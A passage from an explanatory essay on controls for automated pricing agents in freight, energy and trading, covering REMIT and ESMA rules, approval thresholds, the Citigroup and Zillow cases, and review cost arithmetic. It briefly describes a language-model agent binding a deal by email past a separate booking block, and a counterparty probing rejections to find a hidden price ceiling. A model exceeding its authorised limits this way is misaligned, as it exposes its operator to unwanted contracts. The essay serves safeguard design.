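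The operator also has to control the model's messages. If the model can write freely to carriers, it could email "we have a deal at $850" even if the separate program blocks the booking. The carrier could then argue that the email formed a contract. The operator can prevent this by letting only the separate program send prices and acceptances, using standard wording, while the model handles questions about pickup times and trailers.

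Rejections can also reveal the limit. If the program replies that $850 is above the $800 ceiling, the model may repeat that ceiling to the carrier. A refusal that omits the figure reveals less, but if the model tries $850, $825 and $800 in turn, the responses will still show roughly where the ceiling is.

The operator still needs the data checks even if separate code protects the limit from the model, because that code can't correct a limit based on wrong data.

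Agents that follow fixed rules also need limits enforced by separate software. In 2014, RepricerExpress's software failed and listed goods for a penny. Sellers needed a minimum price enforced by a different program, such as one run by the online marketplace.

### What the rules require

Since May 2024, Article 5a of the EU's REMIT regulation has required energy companies that use algorithmic trading to have effective risk controls. Their trading systems must have appropriate limits and prevent erroneous orders. The companies must also test and monitor these systems, prepare for failures, notify their national regulator and the EU agency ACER, and keep records for five years. The article doesn't set numerical limits, but a regulator can ask a company which limits it uses.

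Article 5a came into force less than six months after Kinect's bid, but it might not have applied even if it had been in force, because it is unclear how automatic Kinect's bidding was. The article covers programs that set an order's price, quantity or timing with little or no human intervention, and excludes those that only advise a trader.

ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) presents evidence that many companies ignore the duty to notify of algorithmic trading. Only 671 of 21,169 registered companies, about 3%, had declared that they trade by algorithm. Yet automated systems carried out 70% of the volume traded on the EPEX exchange in 2024, up from 44% in 2020.

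The 3% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because most registered companies don't trade on organised markets. Only 2,812 did in the first quarter of 2026, and 671 is about 24% of that. A few large companies could also account for most of the automated volume. ACER will get better evidence from 29 October 2027, when trading reports must identify the algorithm behind each transaction. ACER (2026) announced the second article in August, on how the agency is adapting its surveillance to automated trading. Later articles are due to cover preventive measures.

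The EU's rules for financial markets are more specific. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must in principle have all of these controls:

- price collars, which block orders too far from a reference price
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a limit on the number of messages sent to the exchange
- a limit on how often an algorithm can repeat a trading strategy without a check

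According to ESMA, a 2024 review found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, although the rules it explains are. The briefing says the rules still apply when a trader authorises every order, as long as a computer has set the price, the quantity or another parameter. The rules don't specifically mention artificial intelligence, so a language model that sets prices for shares must meet the same requirements as any other trading program.

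In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset limits on price or size, and those that appear to be duplicates. They must also block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule in 2012, but its software didn't enforce the required limits, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty the following year.

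No comparable duty seems to exist for a freight broker or an online shop. REMIT covers wholesale energy, and the financial rules cover instruments such as shares and bonds. American freight brokers must have a $75,000 bond or trust fund, which can compensate carriers they fail to pay, but this rule doesn't require them to check an agent's prices. Chain's booking agent works within price limits because the vendor built them in and its customers want them.

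One reason for the difference may be who gets hurt. Kinect's bid changed the electricity price for all of Finland, whereas a broker that books a truck at a bad price mostly harms itself, so the broker already has a financial reason to set limits. That reason is weaker for a broker close to bankruptcy, because its carriers and shippers may bear part of the loss.

### Spending limits in payment systems

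Agent payment protocols are technical standards that let software pay on a person's behalf. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, the user can sign a digital mandate that sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then buy without asking again, and the mandate gives the seller and the payment companies evidence of what the user authorised. The same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

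An automatic limit doesn't depend on the shopping agent's judgement, so a seller can't get around it by persuading the agent. A mandate to spend up to $40 on a kettle should stop a payment of $400, but it won't stop a payment of $39 for a kettle that costs $30 elsewhere. Ten such mandates allow $400 of spending in total, unless the user's bank or another program caps their total.

A limit on payments comes too late to protect a freight broker from a bad offer. The contract binds the broker as soon as the agent accepts, but the broker often pays the carrier weeks after the trip. If the agent agrees to pay $850 and the payment system blocks anything over $800, the broker still owes the carrier $850. Payment limits also don't help sellers, whose agents lose money by charging too little.

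### Do tight limits turn away good business?

Spot prices sometimes jump for good reasons, and a tight limit then blocks profitable contracts. Suppose a snowstorm makes trucks scarce, and a shipper offers the broker $1,500 for a load. The cheapest truck costs $1,200, and insurance and paperwork cost $60, so the broker would gain $240. An agent with a ceiling of $800 would turn the truck down. Similarly, an electricity retailer that never bids above €500 per megawatt-hour may get no power from the auction during a real shortage, and then has to buy it later, possibly for more.

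A limit is worthwhile if enough of the offers it blocks are errors. If each error would have lost $500 and each good contract would have earned $240, the limit saves money when more than about 32% of the blocked offers are errors (240 ÷ 740). On an ordinary day, the share of errors among offers that price a truck at $1,200 may well be that high, but in a snowstorm most such prices will be correct.

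One answer is to let the limit move with the market. ESMA expects firms to consider volatility, liquidity and current price levels when they set their hard blocks. The broker could set its ceiling at 20% above the average price paid for trucks that day, so that the ceiling rises during a storm. But a false market price would also raise the ceiling, just as the manipulated token price raised the limit on YieldBlox's loans, so a moving limit needs a fixed outer limit too. Nord Pool suggests that companies approve a range of limits in advance, so traders can adjust them without repeating the whole approval process.

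The broker could also set a minimum margin instead of limiting the truck's price. The $1,200 truck would pass because the shipper is paying $1,500. This works only if the agent has the correct shipper rate, so it would not have stopped the booking based on the mistyped one.

A broker can set a looser price limit if it tightly caps the number of unusual contracts. It could let its agent book five trucks above the normal $800 ceiling, at up to $1,200 each, before the agent has to stop. If those prices turn out to be errors, the broker has paid at most $2,000 more than its normal ceiling allows (5 × $400). If the storm is real, the broker has five trucks on the road by the time an employee has checked the weather.

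## When should a person have to approve, and does approval catch the error?

An operator can set an approval threshold, a level above which a person must approve a contract before it binds. During a snowstorm, for example, an employee can let the broker's agent hire a $1,200 truck that a fixed ceiling would block. The threshold helps only if it sends reviewers the contracts worth checking and they notice the errors. In 2022, a trader at the bank Citigroup confirmed an order more than 3,000 times larger than intended, even though the total was on the screen.

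### How much authority to give the agent

Under the strictest arrangement, software may advise, but people make every binding offer. BMW Toronto adopted this rule for buy-backs after its chatbot's mistake, and a dealer probably handles few enough buy-backs for staff to make each offer. Nord Pool recommends a similar arrangement for electricity auctions, the "four-eyes principle", under which a second, independent and competent person reviews the final bids. The exchange earns fees from trading and benefits when bidders trust its auctions, but the bidders pay for the reviewers. Nord Pool also advises bidders to automate steps such as copying forecasts between programs, because people make mistakes there too.

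A looser arrangement requires approval only above a threshold. Numeo, which sells an agent that works this way, recommends it to trucking companies in *Set Guardrails Before AI Negotiates Your Freight Rates*. The agent books ordinary loads alone, and a dispatcher approves exceptions, such as a rate below the normal floor, a new broker with no payment history, or a load that could keep the driver waiting for hours at a warehouse. Vendors like Numeo have a reason to recommend enough approval to reassure customers, but not so much that the software stops saving labour.

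A company can also let every contract become binding and have people review a sample afterwards, as auditors do. None of the freight and procurement vendors discussed here promotes this, perhaps because it means admitting that some bad contracts will go through.

In the least strict approach, software checks every request and there is no value above which a person must approve. Pactum advertises this, with "no value threshold and no sampling", for purchase requests inside large companies, which are mostly not spot purchases. It offers the product as a replacement for outsourced staff, so it benefits if human review looks unnecessary. Pactum claims that its software's decisions match those of a customer's own reviewers 99% of the time before it acts alone. It says the software handles 122,000 requests a year, so 1% disagreement would be 1,220 requests. Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision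 is right, since the software and the reviewers may rely on the same wrong record. On the same web page, Pactum promises "a buyer checkpoint every time", which is hard to reconcile with software that acts alone.

project44 grades its freight agent's authority by type of contract. The customer sets the maximum rates, the eligible carriers and the contract terms. The agent may then negotiate renewals alone, but only make recommendations on spot loads, new carriers and expanded lanes.

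This division is sensible because a renewal has an old price to compare against and usually allows more time. But it is not entirely clear from project44's release who awards a spot load. The agent can also launch "mini-bids" (short bidding rounds among carriers) on its own, which normally doesn't commit the customer to anything. It can then "recommend or execute awards" under rules the customer sets, and an award can be binding. A customer may therefore be able to automate the whole process, including the choice of carrier.

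project44 suggests that customers start with recommendations only and give the agent more authority as they come to trust it. A short trial reveals little about rare errors, however. If the agent gets one contract in 500 wrong, there is a 67% chance that the first 200 contracts will contain no error at all.

### What a review has to save

Reviewing a contract before it binds is worthwhile if:

chance the contract is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × loss > cost of review and delay

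Suppose a three-minute check again costs the broker $2 in wages. While the carrier waits, there is a 10% chance that someone else hires the truck and the broker loses its $140 margin, which adds $14. The review therefore costs $16. If 0.2% of contracts are wrong and the reviewer notices 60% of the errors, the threshold is:

$16 ÷ (0.002 × 0.6) = about $13,300

The threshold applies to the possible loss, which can be much smaller or larger than the contract's value. The booking based on the mistyped rate lost $150. Reviewing a contract that could lose that much saves an average of 18 cents, so a broker that reviewed all such bookings would spend nearly 90 times what it saved. Kinect's electricity bid lost at least €38 million by the simple calculation. With the same percentages, reviewing a bid that could lose that much saves an average of about €45,600, enough to pay several people to check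 it.

Reviewers also reject good contracts. If the employee wrongly turns down 2% of them, the broker loses another $2.80 per review and the threshold rises to about $15,700.

The formula undervalues a review that uncovers a repeated error. The stale truck price cost the broker only $50 per contract, but $10,000 a day, or $50,000 over a working week. Suppose an employee checks one finished booking at the end of each day against what the broker paid for the truck. Each check costs $2, since no carrier is waiting. If the employee has a 60% chance of noticing the problem each day, the average loss over the week falls from $50,000 to about $16,500. This assumes the daily checks are independent, but an employee who misses the error on Monday may miss it every day for the same reason.

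Sampling is therefore a low-effort way to find small errors that affect many contracts. It does not protect against a single disastrous order, and would usually miss an error that affects one contract in 500.

### Which contracts to send for review

An operator can send a contract to a person for review when its value is high, its price is far from an independent price, the counterparty is new or the input data is doubtful. The table applies these triggers to four errors from earlier cases and examples.

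| Trigger | Truck booked at $790 on a mistyped shipper rate | $892.50 quote with no fuel surcharge | BMW Toronto's $27,163 offer for a car it valued at $20,000 | Kinect's 5,787 MW bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value above $10,000 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, along with most other car purchases | Catches it |
| Price more than 10% from an independent price | Misses it, because the truck's price was normal | Catches it, 15% too low | Catches it, 36% too high | Catches it only if the check also covers volume |
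| New counterparty | Catches it only if the carrier is new | Catches it only if the shipper is new | Misses it, because he was a past customer | Misses it |
| Doubtful input data | Catches it only with a second record of the rate | Catches it, because the field is blank | Misses it, because the loan balance was accurate | Catches it, because no single wind farm could produce so much |

A new counterparty is a useful warning of fraud or unpaid bills but a poor guide to pricing errors. Contract value shows roughly how much the operator could lose, but not whether the price is wrong. A price deviation suggests that an error is more likely, but a 20% deviation on one truckload matters much less than a 5% deviation on a thousand. A better trigger for approval is the price difference multiplied by the quantity, which estimates the possible loss.

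Even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms, because errors are rare. Suppose two in every 1,000 contracts are wrong, and a price check flags 80% of wrong contracts and 2% of correct ones. For every 1,000 contracts, the check would flag an average of 1.6 wrong ones and about 20 correct ones, so only about 7% of the flagged contracts would be errors.

About 7% of flagged contracts contain a real error, compared with 0.2% of all contracts, so the threshold for flagged contracts falls from $13,300 to about $360. But the reviewer still sees 12 or 13 false alarms for every real error and may start to approve flagged contracts by habit. If the chance of noticing an error drops from 60% to 20%, the threshold triples to about $1,080.

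### What the Citigroup trader saw

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order to sell 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion. A trading algorithm then carried out the sales.

The order passed through several checks where a person could have stopped it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what the trader saw.

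1. The trader checked the order's value in a field that multiplied the quantity by the previous day's index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.
2. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override.
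3. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The missing price feed also disabled a warning meant for this kind of error. The bank had set it to appear when the whole order exceeded $100 million, but the message said only that the software could not calculate the total because it lacked market data. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

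Colleagues missed the error too. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the staff covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As share prices fell, they phoned the bank's trading desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's system had filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed the covering staff 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. Kinect's bid also got past a stand-in trader, and exchange staff missed the alarm it set off.

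The trader discovered the mistake about 11 minutes after the warnings appeared, while checking a separate system that showed the bank's overall risk. It showed a quickly growing $800 million bet on falling share prices, when it should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices. The trader cancelled the order, but the bank lost $48 million on the $1.4 billion of shares it had already sold. The FCA (2024) fined the bank £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

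The regulators focused on how the controls were designed. The FCA criticised a pop-up that traders could dismiss without reading, and found that a hard block on the order's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. The bank added one in London, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident. This limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it would still allow an order 60 times larger than the trader had intended.

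Better design might not have been enough to stop this trader, since the last box showed a single correct figure of $196 billion. After hundreds of warnings and a reassuring but false total, one more confirmation may have seemed routine.

Staff can also stop seeking formal approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed one trading limit 985 times, or more than three times per working day, without the approval that bank policy required.

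The Citigroup case became public because the review failed, whereas a reviewer who catches a bad order usually leaves no public record, so the case doesn't show how often reviewers notice errors. An operator can estimate how often its own reviewers do by occasionally adding harmless test contracts with known errors to the review queue. If they catch 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

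### When managers can override the price

The American property website Zillow lost far more in a business where people did review the software's prices. From 2018, its Zillow Offers programme bought, renovated and resold homes. This was slower than a spot market, but Zillow also made many offers based on computer estimates. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), pricing experts adjusted the algorithm's initial figure, and Zillow deducted the cost of repairs before making a final offer.

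In early 2021, Zillow was buying fewer homes than it had planned and falling behind its main competitor. Managers responded with a programme called Project Ketchup. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises the investors' allegations that managers raised the algorithm's prices by up to 7% and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the programme. It admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to reduce their value in its accounts by up to $569 million. The investors' law firm, Hagens Berman (2024), divides this into $304 million for homes bought in the third quarter and up to $265 million for those Zillow expected to buy in the fourth.

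The complaint quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the analysts who confirmed prices were "routinely overruled", because the system automatically added money to the figures they suggested. If that is accurate, Zillow's reviewers could object to a price but could not enforce their objections.

The managers had some reason to raise prices. Zillow wanted its profit or loss on a home to stay within 2% of the price, but it had earned about 5.5% before interest in the first quarter of 2021, partly because house prices were rising unusually fast. Paying an extra 7% would have turned that profit into a loss of about 1.5%, which was within the target range, but only if house prices kept rising as quickly and the estimates were otherwise accurate.

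Zillow blamed its inability to forecast prices and a shortage of capacity to process the homes it had bought. The investors blame the managers, and both explanations are probably partly right. The write-down was about $31,600 per home. Zillow planned to sell some 7,000 of the homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. The maximum addition of 7% would be $28,000 on a $400,000 home, so even adding it to every price would not quite explain the write-down.

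The investors claim that Zillow misled them about the programme, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the decision to let them sue as a group, and Zillow (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

If the investors' account is right, letting someone with a sales target change the software's price can be as dangerous as a software error. An operator could let any reviewer stop an offer or make it more cautious, but require a second person, whose pay doesn't depend on sales, to approve a riskier price. It should apply the same rule to automatic additions, because one setting can change thousands of offers without anyone checking each one.

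### Giving reviewers a fair chance

A reviewer who sees only the agent's data will probably approve its mistakes. With the mistyped shipper rate, the approval screen would show income of $1,000 and a truck for $790, which looks like a good deal. The reviewer also needs to see the shipper's original order. The reviewer could also enter the expected total before seeing the agent's figure. If a Citigroup trader had been required to do this, the trader would have entered $58 million, and the software could have compared that with the order's value of $444 billion. If the price feed is down, the software should block the order until someone finds a price elsewhere.

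Warnings should be few, and the important ones should stop the transaction. A single message that an order is 7,000 times larger than expected is more useful than 711 messages about individual shares. Nord Pool also recommends highlighting flagged figures, for example with colours, and training staff to interpret them. If an operator lets too many alerts block transactions, it will encourage employees to find ways around them, so it has to drop triggers that rarely find an error.

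### Contracts just below the threshold

If an operator requires approval for contracts above $10,000, an agent can still spend $15,800 without approval by hiring 20 trucks in separate $790 contracts. The agent may do this in the normal course of business, but a counterparty that knows the threshold can also split a large deal into smaller ones to avoid scrutiny.

A limit on each order can miss the combined effect of related orders, as happened at Citigroup in May 2018. An exchange rejected the bank's order to buy about 3.5 million shares of one company because the order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff split it into two orders. The first, for 2 million shares, went into the closing auction with no price limit, but the second was too late. Staff also noticed too late that the exchange had rejected a matching order to sell. The purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost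 $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, large orders had to be split to satisfy the exchange, so this was not an attempt to avoid review.

A cumulative trigger adds up the possible losses on contracts that share a counterparty, a lane or a data feed. It can send the case to a reviewer while the agent continues with unrelated work, whereas a cap on total exposure stops the agent. If each booking could lose $150, the possible losses on one shipper's loads would pass the $13,300 threshold at the 89th booking. The operator can also look for an unusual number of contracts just below the threshold, though honest sellers may prefer round prices such as $9,900.

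### When nobody answers in time

Review takes time that a spot market may not allow. A day's electricity auction in Europe has 96 prices, so a second person spending one minute on each would need 96 minutes. If the forecast arrives at 11:00 and bidding closes at noon, the reviewer has to concentrate on the largest changes. In freight, Numeo's sample rules allow only 30 minutes without a reply on busy lanes, but they don't specify what happens if it is the dispatcher who doesn't reply.

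The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer. If silence counts as approval, the review gives no protection while the reviewer is away. If it counts as refusal, the broker can lose a good truck. Refusal is usually safer when the broker hasn't promised the shipper anything, as it is when a data feed fails. Once the broker has promised a truck, an unanswered request should go to a second employee. If that person doesn't answer either, the agent should be allowed to book up to the preset maximum. In an electricity auction, a bidder can leave an earlier safety bid in place until someone approves the new one.

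The agent also has to tell the counterparty that the price is subject to approval, since an email announcing a deal may bind the broker before anyone reads the approval request.
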